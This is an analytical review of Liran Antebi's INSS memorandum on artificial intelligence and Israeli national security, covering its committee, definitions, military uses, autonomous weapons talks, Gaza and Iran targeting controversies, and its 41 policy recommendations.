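# Liran Antebi's memorandum "Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel" (INSS, 2020–2021)

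## The memorandum, its contributors and its structure

In September 2020 the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, published Liran Antebi's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2020), a Hebrew study of what artificial intelligence (AI) means for Israel's security. It is Memorandum 205 in the institute's series and has a preface from July 2020. The English edition, Antebi (2021), came out in February 2021 as Memorandum 207, with a preface from October 2020. The two editions make the same case in nearly the same order, but the English translation contains slips, a few of which change Antebi's claims.

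Antebi's study has two aims. One is to give commanders, managers and decision makers a general guide to the terms and core issues, which she calls in Hebrew a "guide for the perplexed", the title of Maimonides' medieval treatise. The other is to recommend an AI policy for national security. The recommendation starts from the explicit assumption that AI is a fundamental capability, that Israel needs it, and that Israel must keep its place in a global race. The study is therefore mostly about how Israel should pursue AI for its security, and much less about whether it should.

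INSS was founded in 2006 and incorporates the older Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. It writes primarily for policymakers and the defence establishment, then for academics, opinion makers and the general public. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the institute as independent, nonpartisan and non-governmental, but also shows its close ties to the army. Before the June 2025 war with Iran, the chief of staff of the IDF (the Israel Defense Forces) asked the institute's director, a reserve major general, to serve as "Shadow Commander" of military intelligence during the operation. A central directorate of the defence establishment also chose INSS as its research partner for redesigning its own role. Annual reports are written partly to impress donors, and these events came years after the memorandum, but the list of people who advised Antebi in 2019 suggests much the same closeness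 to the army.

### Antebi and the expert committee

According to Tel Aviv University's *Researchers* page, Antebi formerly directed the Advanced Technologies and National Security Program at INSS and is now a senior visiting researcher at the university's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security. She works on AI, unmanned aircraft, robotics and military autonomy, and advises militaries, governments and companies on adopting such technology. By September 2025 she was also vice-president of strategy at a firm called Shifters AI, according to Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, a report on a conference talk.

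INSS convened a committee of experts in 2019 to recommend a policy. Antebi names twelve members in her preface.

| Affiliation at the time | Members |
|---|---|
| Serving officers | Lt. Col. Chen Weitz, chief data officer of the IDF's telecommunications branch; Lt. Col. Eran Dahan, head of AI at the Administration for the Development of Weapons and Technological Infrastructure, Israel's military research directorate |
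| Government offices | Elisha Stoin, head of horizon scanning at the Ministry of Intelligence; "Mr. Tal", head of the data science group at the Prime Minister's Office |
| INSS | Itai Brun, deputy director; Shmuel Even and Sasson Hadad, senior research fellows; Uri Friedman, intern |
| Industry | Uri Eliabayev, AI consultant and founder of Machine & Deep Learning Israel; Dror Ben-David, head of AI at the company Matrix |
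| Tel Aviv University | Gil Baram, research director at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop |
| Formerly IDF | Col. (res.) Boaz Zalmanovich, who had headed a doctrine branch in the Operations Division |

Four of the twelve members worked for bodies that the study advises. People who run data and AI units for the army or the Prime Minister's Office know well what those units lack, but their units would also gain from a recommendation to spend more on AI. Five members held an army rank: Weitz, Dahan, Zalmanovich, and the reserve brigadier generals Brun and Hadad.

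Nobody on the list is described as a lawyer or an ethicist or holds a post in either field, though some members may have had such training. This gap matters because Antebi recommends an ethical code for AI in the security establishment (the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services) and wants Israel to decide, on legal and moral grounds, which systems must keep a human supervisor.

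Inbar Dolinko, the research assistant in Antebi's programme, managed the committee's work, reviewed material, wrote and edited, and in Antebi's words "greatly influenced the nature and content" of the document. Zalmanovich and Ben-David commented on successive drafts. Only Antebi's name appears on the title page, and she takes sole responsibility for every claim and error. The memorandum therefore cannot be taken as the view of the IDF or the government, even though officers and officials contributed to it.

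### Method

Antebi drew on academic research, policy documents, interviews with experts and professionals, and the conclusions of the committee's meetings. She credits the meetings with shaping the study's concepts, list of challenges and recommendations, which contain most of the material specific to Israel.

The evidence is therefore uneven. Antebi cites published work in endnotes when she surveys the technology or other countries' programmes, but the committee's discussions are unpublished, and a reader cannot tell who held which view, whether anyone dissented, or how many people she interviewed. In the Hebrew chapter on challenges, for example, she remarks without a supporting note that security bodies used to delete their sensor data from time to time because storage was scarce and expensive. Readers have to take this on trust, though it is plausible and the kind of thing an army's chief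 data officer would know.

Such a method can show what a well-placed group of practitioners believed about Israel's needs in 2019 and 2020, but it gives little help in judging whether they were right or whether colleagues outside the group would have agreed.

### The three parts

Part I explains the technology in five chapters. The first covers history and definitions, the second covers the main subfields, such as machine learning and computer vision, and the third covers security uses, from intelligence analysis to disaster warning. The fourth describes technologies that AI depends on or supports, including cloud computing, quantum computing and drone swarms. The fifth, which is two pages long, discusses general AI, meaning a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Antebi wrote in 2020 that no such system existed and that opinion was divided on whether one would appear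 within at least the next two decades. She classed all AI then in use as narrow AI, built for specific problems.

Part II covers the international arena. Chapter six compares the leading countries. Chapter seven considers how AI might affect relations between states, including the risk of "hyperwar", a war run at machine speed in which people can barely influence decisions. Chapter eight is a case study of autonomous weapon systems, which can find, identify and attack a target without direct human input. Antebi uses the long international debate over these weapons to test how fast law restrains a new military technology, and concludes that it does so slowly.

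Israel becomes the subject only in Part III. Chapter nine reviews the country's AI sector, and chapter ten its security concept. Chapter eleven, the longest, lists the challenges of developing and using AI. Chapter twelve gives the recommendations, mainly a strategy and a central authority to run AI policy for the whole state. (The Hebrew edition has the same content in eleven numbered chapters and an unnumbered conclusion.) In the English edition, the first eight chapters, which form the guide, fill about fifty pages, and the last four, which form the policy paper, fill about forty. The recommendations take up eight pages, and there is a twenty-page digest at the front.

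### The working definition of AI

A policy on AI needs a way to determine what it covers, and Antebi spends several pages of chapter one on this problem. She sees two reasons why no agreed definition exists: researchers approach the field in very different ways, and neuroscience and philosophy have not produced a settled account of intelligence itself.

Antebi begins with Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who defined AI as "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". She likes the definition's breadth but objects that it rests on human intelligence, a term the sciences have not defined. (In the garbled English sentence, she seems to object that Minsky leaves the word out, but in the Hebrew she clearly objects to his using it.) She also has a practical objection, which is that officials need a definition that separates relevant cases from irrelevant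 ones, and Minsky's does not do this.

The definition in Section 238 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 is at the opposite extreme. Its five clauses cover, among other things, systems that act in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, systems that learn from data, and systems designed to think or act like a human. Antebi grants that it suits legislation and excludes ordinary software well, but she finds it too long and too technical for her readers.

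That leaves the definition used by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency: a "programmed ability to process information". It is short, avoids the dispute over human intelligence, and leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary computing. Antebi partly accepts this breadth because she does not want to exclude the first of DARPA's three waves of AI, whose methods remain useful in cyber defence, for instance. In that wave, experts wrote their knowledge into fixed rules, as in tax software and early chess programs. Such systems can reason over narrow problems but cannot learn. In the second wave, programmers train statistical models on many examples, and these models classify and predict well but reason very little. The third wave, still in development when she wrote, would consist of systems that build their own models of a situation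 and can explain their conclusions.

Still, she agrees that not every computer uses AI. An automatic door or a washing machine only carries out preset reactions, whereas an AI system combines information from several sources, analyses it at once and acts on the result. She therefore narrows DARPA's definition, for officials who must decide whether a product counts as AI, to machines creating new knowledge and insights from information. The Hebrew edition, but not the English, attributes this narrower version to the committee's discussions, one of the few places where the committee's contribution is visible.

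In the final working definition, AI is the use of information and computer systems either to display behaviour that *appears* intelligent or to create new knowledge and insights.

The first half of the definition reuses the word for which Antebi rejected Minsky's. "Appears" softens it, since an observer can judge appearances without a theory of the mind, but two observers may still disagree. The second half may not cover tax software, which Antebi counts as first-wave AI, because it is far from obvious that a program applying known rules to a tax return creates knowledge that nobody had. These problems matter little in a guide for beginners. They matter more for policy, because Antebi also wants safety standards and export rules for AI systems, and whoever applied them would have to decide which programs they cover. The English edition also departs from the definition. Its preface opens by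 calling AI a name for "simulating intelligent human behavior", while the Hebrew preface uses the working definition almost word for word.

### Israel's security concept

Antebi defines national security as a nation's ability to protect its citizens and its internal values from threats, and notes that broader definitions now also cover the economy, food, health and political rights. A state's security concept sets out its national goals, the obstacles to them, and the means it will use.

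When Antebi wrote the memorandum, Israel had no national security concept in a document approved by the government or by the Knesset, its parliament. Its traditional concept had three pillars: deterrence, early warning and decisive defeat of the enemy. Defence was added later as a fourth. The closest thing to an official text was the 2006 report of a government committee led by Dan Meridor. The defence minister at the time adopted the report and parts of it were put into practice, but the cabinet never approved it, and much of it is still secret.

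This has begun to change. According to the Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025), the Knesset passed a law in June 2025 that requires each new government to approve a security strategy within five months of taking office. The strategy stays confidential, but the government must publish a summary. INSS says the law builds on years of work by researchers affiliated with the institute. On 18 October 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu issued a written security concept. In the unofficial translation in IMRA's *Israel's National Security Concept* (2026), it puts prevention and attack ahead of containment and defence, and lists superiority in the most advanced technologies among its principles.

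That text may not last. Al-Monitor's *What Israel's next government could look like as Eisenkot divides top posts* (2026) describes Gadi Eisenkot as the next prime minister, and his government will have to submit a strategy to the Knesset under the new law. Eisenkot was the IDF's chief of staff in 2018, when he issued the *IDF Strategy* against which Antebi measures AI's usefulness to the army. *The Challenge of Formulating Israel’s First Official National Security Strategy*, written before the 2026 election at the BESA Center, another Israeli think tank, warns that the National Security Council, which has to draft the strategy, may be too weak to produce more than a superficial one.

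Antebi claims that AI could help Israel achieve and maintain each of the four pillars, either inside existing military systems or through new ones. She also claims that it could affect five broader dimensions of Israel's security: internal and external security, foreign relations, the economy, the capacity to govern, and the strength of civil society. The English translation badly misrepresents this second claim by stating that AI has "significantly affected" all five for the past two decades, whereas the Hebrew states only that it *has the potential* to affect them. The chapter offers no evidence for the stronger statement.

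Antebi gives little support even for the weaker version of the claim. For defence, she points to the AI already used in air defence systems, and for early warning, to its wide use in military intelligence and telecommunications. She adds that planning and simulation software can help the IDF learn and prepare operations, and that AI could multiply Israel's existing advantage in unmanned systems and cyber. The chapter gives no examples specific to deterrence or decisive defeat. An army that finds targets faster may win faster and frighten its enemies more, but Antebi does not spell out this link. In her preface, she mentions an expert view that AI might bring stability through deterrence, again without saying how.

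## What AI does for armies, intelligence and civil protection, and what could go wrong

Antebi reports that the IDF usually divides its AI applications into two groups. The first replaces "hard workers" in tasks such as translating and interpreting images, most of which are endless ("Sisyphean" in Antebi's Hebrew chapter). The second helps people make decisions, for instance in planning and forecasting, though a few of its systems make the decisions themselves.

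The division is useful but imprecise. Software that picks ten minutes out of a month of drone video saves an analyst much tedious work, but it also determines what the analyst never sees. An army can therefore describe a targeting system as help for overworked analysts while critics say it chooses the targets, and roughly this disagreement arose over Gaza.

### The main uses

Most of the examples in Antebi's third chapter are American.

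| Field | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Project Maven, begun by the US Department of Defense with Google | Analyses video that drones collect |
| Logistics | Maintenance of the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicles, with IBM's Watson | Plans repairs from the vehicles' own sensor data |
| Vehicles | Unmanned patrol vehicles | Drive partly on their own, but mostly still rely on people |
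| Weapons | Harop, an Israeli loitering munition | Circles over an area, finds a radar by its signal and attacks it |
| Planning | Chinese war games | Simulate battles for an army with little combat experience |
| Command and control | The US Air Force's MDC2, in development in 2020 | Combines data from air, space, sea, land and cyber operations into one picture |
| Cyber | DeepLocker, malware that IBM developed | Hides its purpose until it recognises the target's face or voice |
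| Disaster warning | Google's flood forecasts in India | Predict floods and warn people in danger through Google's maps and search |

Armies have used AI longest in logistics. Antebi writes that software for planning the movement of American forces in the first Gulf War repaid thirty years of investment in AI research. Armies trail the car industry in self-driving vehicles because military driving is harder. A car on a paved road follows traffic signals, while a military vehicle may cross open ground where an enemy is trying to outwit it. Antebi also cites an estimate that AI systems for disaster warning could save millions of lives, without giving its source.

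Whether the Harop operates autonomously depends partly on how the army using it chooses to operate it. Antebi describes it as able to find and attack a target with no human intervention, but it can also work with an operator who watches through its camera and can call off the attack. Similarly, the Iron Dome and Patriot air defence systems have human operators because the countries that run them decided on principle that they must.

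### Why intelligence work depends on AI

Antebi considers AI a necessity in intelligence because sensors collect more than people can go through, and much of the material is unstructured, such as video, speech and free text. An agency that keeps collecting at this rate will leave most of it unread unless it uses AI. She adds that AI can produce insights that earlier methods could not.

It is hard to dispute that there is too much data for people to process unaided, but this is a better argument for giving AI routine work than for letting it make judgements. An agency may need software to transcribe ten thousand phone calls without needing it to rate which callers are dangerous.

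As evidence of results, Antebi cites a machine-learning project that won a prime minister's award in 2018 for the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. She writes that it helped prevent hundreds of terrorist attacks by analysing data from many kinds of sources. In June 2023 the service's director said that AI had helped it foil substantial threats, according to a news story in Tel Aviv University's *Press Kit* (2023). Outsiders cannot check either claim, and it is always difficult to know whether an arrested suspect would have attacked.

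Less than four months later Hamas attacked southern Israel, and the intelligence services gave no effective warning. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, put much of the blame on a long-held belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. Officers had obtained a version of the attack plan and judged it unrealistic. More software might have detected more signs, but people with the same belief would have interpreted them.

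### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

UN discussions on autonomous weapon systems began in 2014, and states set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. By 2020 the group had not even agreed on a definition. Antebi doubts that it will get much further. She argues that limits would need the cooperation of all countries, including the United States and Russia, which want to keep their military superiority and prefer to regulate a technology after developing it. The systems also change faster than diplomats work. She concludes that each state should settle its own position to protect its interests. Israel has a stake in this advice, since she lists it elsewhere, with the United States, among the countries that have an advantage in the field and do not want to restrict themselves.

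Antebi reports the objections to autonomous weapons fairly. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh harm to civilians against military gain. That gain changes as the battle develops and can't be reduced to a single number, so programmers have no simple value to encode. It is also unclear who should stand trial when a weapon acting on its own kills the wrong people.

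A stronger argument for a treaty would hold even if machines became very good at recognising civilians. The laws of war bind the people who plan and order an attack. A commander who releases a weapon that will strike whatever fits a profile, at a time and place nobody has chosen, cannot judge whether the strike is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued along these lines since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain.

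Antebi's claim that limits require every country to take part is also too strong. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had widely adopted them, under the same UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia, so a ban without the great powers may fail among the states most likely to need the weapon.

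The latest round of talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico and NPR, reports that the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and that a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Russia used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel also resisted binding rules, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Countries that wanted a treaty, such as Austria and Brazil, softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

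The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, and it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, argued for human control before the UN Security Council.

Antebi's forecast has held up well, since twelve years of talks have produced no limits on autonomous weapons. Her advice is less convincing, because Israel can have a clear position of its own and still face enemies with cheap autonomous weapons. If every state simply protects its interests, the likely result is the arms race she warns about elsewhere.

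### Who should decide, the person or the machine

In the chapter on challenges, Antebi points out that people also make grave mistakes. She concludes that it is better to rely on a machine if it makes fewer mistakes, even when its decisions cannot be explained, except in areas where a state decides on principle not to, for moral or legal reasons. In her final recommendations, however, she recommends prioritizing research on AI that helps people over research on AI that replaces them, until the technology has proved reliable and safe and the state has settled the legal and administrative issues.

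The English edition makes the two look further apart than they are, because it says that relying on the better machine "is better", while Antebi's Hebrew text says only that it *may be* better.

I would not call the two ideas contradictory, since one is about using a system and the other about where to spend research money. On paper they also fit together as a sequence of building systems that assist, measuring them, and handing over a task once the machine has proved reliable.

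 The difficulty is that the sequence depends on a test of reliability that Antebi never describes.

A low error rate would not by itself justify using AI to propose targets, because a machine that proposes more targets can make more mistakes in total. If analysts propose 100 targets a month and get one in ten wrong, they make ten mistakes. A machine that proposes 1,000 and gets one in twenty wrong would make 50, despite having half the error rate. An army might still accept this if the extra strikes shortened the war, but it would have to argue for that separately.

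It is also not always clear whether a system helps a person or replaces one. Antebi acknowledges that requiring a person to take part before the system acts (keeping a "human in the loop") slows the system down, and that an enemy may not accept the delay. Under this pressure, an army can keep the person but shorten the review until the approval means very little. Antebi wants some human involvement wherever a system uses lethal force, but does not specify how much time or information the person involved should have. The code of ethics she recommends would be the natural place to set this out.

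### Black boxes, old data and dependence

Many AI systems are "black boxes" that give an answer but cannot show how they reached it. Antebi thinks this matters especially in security, where a problem usually has several solutions and a commander needs to see the considerations behind each. Her central question is whether the person and the machine understand the goal, and the limits on pursuing it, in the same way. She does not expect explanations to solve everything, because one that satisfies a researcher may be useless to an officer in the field, and some systems must act too fast for anyone to read one.

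Antebi's warning about data is more specific and probably more important. Security bodies collect most of their data in routine times, so their systems learn from normal life but must also work in war, when people behave differently. Antebi compares this to preparing for the previous war. Rare events add to the problem, because one or a few images of something strategically important are not enough to train on. The gap between routine and war also undermines the test of reliability, because a system that makes fewer errors than people in peacetime trials may make more than they do in the first week of fighting.

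An army that needs AI for most of its tools also risks being largely disabled at once by a power cut, a server cooling failure, a software fault or a cyberattack. Antebi therefore wants Israel to maintain weapons, vehicles and communications that work without AI. This costs money, and it may leave Israel at a disadvantage against enemies willing to depend on AI completely. Israeli state auditors have since addressed part of this problem by proposing an updated framework for auditing how well the defence establishment protects unmanned systems (Dahan, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threats to Unmanned Defence Systems in the Age of AI*).

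### The record in Gaza

Israel had used AI to find targets before October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that a machine produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year. In November 2023 the IDF publicised Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that helps it produce targets quickly. The defence ministry also worked with start-ups such as Smart Shooter, Xtend and Robotican (Darwish, *Tactical AI*, 2024).

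The most serious accusations concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the lists early in the war although it knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. Officers also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

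The IDF rejects this account. It says that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders must assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

The two sides agree that the software existed and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about how much those people checked, and outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. Six sources with similar stories are substantial evidence, but they are anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. If the officers are right, people set the permitted number of civilian deaths, and better software would not have changed it.

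The dispute over Lavender is awkward for Antebi's recommendation to put AI that helps people first. By the army's account, Lavender is that kind of AI. The officers also describe a system that formally assists a person, but they say that person did almost nothing. A minimum standard for human review would distinguish the two cases, which a preference for AI that helps people does not.

Her warning about data fits the officers' account better. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers because the people who prepared it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. War also changes what the data mean. Moving house often might be suspicious in a quiet year, but it is very weak evidence against anyone once most of the population has fled.

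### Iran, Ukraine and the pace of war

Project Maven, Antebi's first example of AI in intelligence, has grown much larger. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US Central Command used Maven with large language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, according to Ynetnews' *The first AI war*. The article cites a report in The Times of London that 20 people could identify targets in Iran, a task that had taken a unit of 2,000 soldiers during the invasion of Iraq. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

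One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind the current Maven system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, this was a familiar kind of failure that AI made easier to repeat quickly, because 20 people have far less time per target than 2,000 to notice that a building has become a school.

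Antebi describes hyperwar, in which AI could shorten a commander's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting until reactions are almost immediate. Two rival systems trained on different data could also interact in ways that neither side had foreseen, even if each seemed safe alone. She allows that such speed might sometimes deter an enemy, but mostly she considers it destabilising, above all if it affects nuclear weapons. The wars in Gaza and Iran did not amount to hyperwar, because AI sped up one side's search for targets while people still chose when to start and stop. They therefore support her worry about pace much more than her worry about machines escalating against each other, which neither war really tested.

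In "Advanced Technologies: A Lot, Fast and Not Only Military", a Hebrew chapter for an INSS book on Ukraine, Antebi (2024) describes the war between two technologically capable states as a testing ground for many kinds of equipment, above all for the widespread use of AI and drones. She argues that the war has tested a number of the assumptions on which advanced armies built their forces, and that it has given drones an enormous push. In 2020 she wrote mostly about advanced systems from large defence programmes. The change of emphasis makes her earlier concern about small states and armed groups with commercial technology look well founded.

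### General AI

Antebi saw three obstacles to general AI: nobody could define or measure it, neuroscience could not explain how people learn and generalise so quickly, and the hardware was too weak. She still took the dangers seriously. The first country to build it would gain a large advantage, so competitors might neglect safety. A small group might also abuse the technology, and its makers might fail to control it.

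In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the best public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This does not meet the "employment test" that Antebi mentions, which requires a machine to perform a wide range of important jobs. But her two categories no longer cover the field well. Claude is not narrow AI in her sense, because nobody built it for one cluster of problems. Developers also got this far without the account of human learning that she thought they might need. Armies already use such models in war, but her proposals for safety and human control mostly assume systems that can be tested for a known task.

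## Israel's strengths and gaps, and what the memorandum recommends

Antebi attributes Israel's technological strength largely to the way people move between the army, the universities and industry. Israel conscripts young people after school, and the army sends some of the most talented to technological units such as Unit 8200 of military intelligence. After their service, many study, join a company or found one, and return to the army for reserve duty. Antebi calls this "double feeding" because the army supplies industry with trained workers and reservists bring what they learned in industry back to the army.

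Antebi compares Israel with other countries in two diagrams. Typically, industry gets graduates and scientific knowledge from universities, and projects and money from the defence establishment, which it supplies with technology. Israel has these links and several more. Soldiers reach university already trained, veterans build start-ups on what they learned in the military, the defence establishment funds or joins academic projects, and reservists know from experience what the army needs.

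Antebi thinks that being small helps too. Many Israeli technology companies are close to the government and the army, whereas a continent separates Washington from Silicon Valley. She adds that in many Israeli organisations, including some military units, junior people can speak directly to senior ones. (The English edition has a direct link between "senior and high-ranking personnel", which loses the point.)

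The argument works better for the internet boom of the 1990s, Antebi's historical example, than for AI. Communications technology from the security establishment and the universities helped Israel profit from the internet, and companies such as Check Point and Amdocs built the country's reputation in the field. But in her chapter on challenges, she writes that companies now do most of the development and the army adapts the results.

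AI also depends more on long university study. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a civilian plan, reports that 47 percent of founders of AI companies have a technological degree, compared with 39 percent of founders of other high-tech companies. The authority also cites OECD researchers who think that compulsory service delays study and pushes graduates into work before they take a higher degree. Antebi claims that veterans of Unit 8200 solve complex problems faster than university graduates without such experience, but gives no source. Conscription may well give Israel more good programmers but fewer AI researchers.

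### Companies, investment and drones

Antebi's figures, now dated, show why Israel looked strong to her in 2020. The number of Israeli companies working in AI rose from 512 in 2014 to 1,150 in 2018, when they raised about $2.25 billion, a record at the time. The count includes both firms that develop the core technology and firms that use AI in another product, such as cybersecurity software. The count comes from an article on the Forbes page of Start-Up Nation Central, an organisation that promotes Israeli technology. By 2025, about a quarter of the country's high-tech companies were AI companies, according to the Israel Innovation Authority.

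Israel was the world's leading exporter of drones from 2005 to 2013, with sales of about $4.62 billion. In the 2006 Lebanon war, its unmanned aircraft flew more hours than its fighter jets, which Antebi describes as a first in the history of war. She also cites a diplomatic benefit from selling drones to Russia, which in exchange held back S-300 air defence missiles from Iran. Russia eventually delivered the missiles in 2016.

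Another of her examples is weaker than it looks. She reports that the consultancy KPMG ranked Israel first of 25 countries for technology and entrepreneurship in self-driving cars, mainly because of its entrepreneurs' military experience, but the article she cites is headlined "Despite Tech Prowess, Israel Ranks Low on Autonomous Vehicle Readiness".

These numbers are decent evidence of a strong commercial sector but a poor measure of the army's own AI, because a start-up can raise a lot of money, sell everything abroad and never work with the IDF.

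### One sentence in two editions

In chapter nine, the Hebrew and English editions differ on where Israel's advantage in AI lies. In the Hebrew, Antebi writes that Israel seems to have no special advantages in AI in areas such as big data or hardware, and that its relative advantage comes from the strength of its ecosystem. According to the English edition, Israel has no special advantages in AI in general, but its ecosystem gives it an edge in big data and hardware.

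Antebi almost certainly meant the Hebrew version. She writes in both editions of the chapter on challenges that Israel has too few servers and no national infrastructure for AI, and that security bodies have deleted much of their sensor data. A reader of the English chapter nine would count as strengths two things she considers main weaknesses, and would struggle to see why she later treats infrastructure as urgent. The English sentence would be defensible if "hardware" meant chip design, which Israeli engineers do for several foreign companies, but that work does not supply the army with servers.

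Later rankings are also consistent with the Hebrew version. The Israel Innovation Authority cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranked Israel first in the world for concentration of AI talent, and the Tortoise AI Index, which ranked it only 26th for infrastructure. In 2025 the authority still listed shortages of computing power and of experts among Israel's main problems.

### What the security establishment lacks

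Secrecy causes or worsens several of the gaps that Antebi describes. Security bodies keep their networks separate from the outside world, so they cannot use commercial clouds. In many cases they cannot use each other's data centres, and sometimes even two units in the same organisation cannot share them. Each body is therefore limited to its own computers and data. Security bodies also avoid sharing algorithms and results, for fear that someone could work out the secret data from them.

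These rules make the shortage of data worse. If several agencies each hold a few images of a rare target, together they might have enough to train a system, but the rules keep them from finding out. Much of the older data that survives also needs cleaning and reorganizing before an AI system can learn from it.

Because of secrecy, technical staff also seldom move between security organisations, so a good data scientist in a small unit may have nowhere to go but industry, which offers better conditions. Foreign technology giants have opened AI centres in Israel, which Antebi welcomes for their economic benefits, but they compete for the same people. The movement of people between the army and industry, which she praises in chapter nine, thus contributes to the staff shortage she describes in chapter eleven, because industry hires people the army has trained and reserve duty brings them back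 for only part of the year.

The remaining gaps have more to do with money and bureaucracy. Some security and government bodies lacked a proper AI budget or had none at all, partly because AI was new and partly because they expected to use civilian products later. According to the Hebrew edition, these bodies did much less in AI than in cyber. Antebi thinks relying on civilian products is risky, because a system trained for civilian needs may give the wrong answer to a military problem, and because intelligence agencies have problems for which no civilian data exist. She writes in the English edition that the security establishment does no independent research and development, but in the Hebrew edition that it does almost none.

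Buying from civilian companies is slow. Start-ups often lack the staff to get through a long military contract, and security bodies hesitate to depend on a company that may soon close. Companies worry about their intellectual property and export controls if the state classes their product as military. The army normally tests several versions of a system, settles on one and distributes it with instructions, which is hard to do with software that keeps changing.

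Finally, many of the senior people who approve purchases do not know what AI can do, and commanders are reluctant to act on its analyses. Antebi counts this reluctance as an obstacle, but it may reflect a sound understanding of the systems, given her own warnings about black boxes and peacetime data. Teaching officers about AI could therefore make some of them more sceptical.

### Iran's ninth place and Israel's forty-sixth

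Antebi also wants Israel to worry about its adversaries' progress, above all Iran's. She cites a ranking of 152 countries by the number of AI publications in 2018. Iran came ninth, the highest in the Middle East, and Israel came 46th. She argues that Iran invests heavily in the field and can move quickly because its authoritarian government controls industry, universities and the army.

A count of papers roughly measures how many academics work on a subject and how much they publish. It favours large countries, and Iran has about nine times as many people as Israel. It also misses classified research and research that companies don't publish, which is a serious omission for Israel because its AI work is concentrated in companies and the army.

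Israel does much better on measures that account for influence or population size. *Scientific publications in the subject area of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an Iranian study of papers from 1996 to 2014, ranked Iran first in the Middle East with 5,156 documents, but Israel first in citations, citations per document and international cooperation. The Israel Innovation Authority reports that Israel produced 0.5 percent of the world's AI papers between 2017 and 2023 and received 2.1 percent of the citations, about four times the average per paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) lists Israel among the countries with relatively many deep-learning papers per person. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because papers with foreign co-authors tend to attract more of them.

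Iran's ninth place in number of publications still matters, because a country that publishes so much trains many people who can follow the research and adapt open software. This may be enough to improve cheap drones or cyberattacks. The ranking is not evidence that Iran's army has better AI than Israel's, and Antebi does not claim that it is. But she gives the publication count without the citations, which makes Israel look much further behind than it was.

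### The 41 recommendations

Chapter twelve has 41 recommendations in seven fields. Antebi limits them mostly to the "hard", military side of national security.

| Field | Number | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 5 | Write a national AI strategy and create a national AI body to manage it; adopt a multi-year programme like the one for cyber; make the security establishment more flexible |
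| Research and development | 10 | Consider adding AI at once to fields where Israel already leads, such as drones; build on civilian AI; write a national data strategy; develop Hebrew language processing; for now, favour AI that helps people over AI that replaces them |
| Budgeting, financing and national infrastructure | 6 | Find a national solution for hardware, cloud and internet connections, with a continuing budget; decide where to invest and where Israel is too small to go it alone; spend more on civilian AI |
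| Human resources | 4 | Manage staff across all security bodies; fund incentives to recruit and keep talent; teach non-technical staff, including senior ones, about AI; invest in science and mathematics education |
| Ethics, legislation, standards and safety | 7 | Set up organisations to write safety standards and supervise the use of AI; write an ethical code; decide which systems must keep human control; review export rules |
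| Knowledge sharing | 3 | Set up ways for security bodies to share knowledge; create a uniform post, such as head of data science, in each body, and a permanent forum |
| International affairs | 6 | Track the AI capabilities of other states and companies to avoid surprise; do more joint research; join or lead a coalition of countries; decide which uses of AI to restrict by treaty, if any |

Two mistakes in the English chapter could mislead a reader. It recommends giving personnel "non-technological training", but in the Hebrew Antebi recommends training non-technological personnel to understand AI. The English also gives "expendability" as a reason for keeping human control over some systems. The Hebrew word means redundancy, so the person serves as a backup.

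Some of Antebi's recommendations have a clear economic rationale that she does not spell out. For example, she wants the state to develop Hebrew language processing because the security establishment works in Hebrew and because it would strengthen local industry. According to the Israel Innovation Authority, the world has only about 15 million Hebrew speakers, too few for a company to recover the tens of millions of dollars that a Hebrew language model would cost. If so, companies will not build one without help, and the army may face a long delay if it relies on a civilian product.

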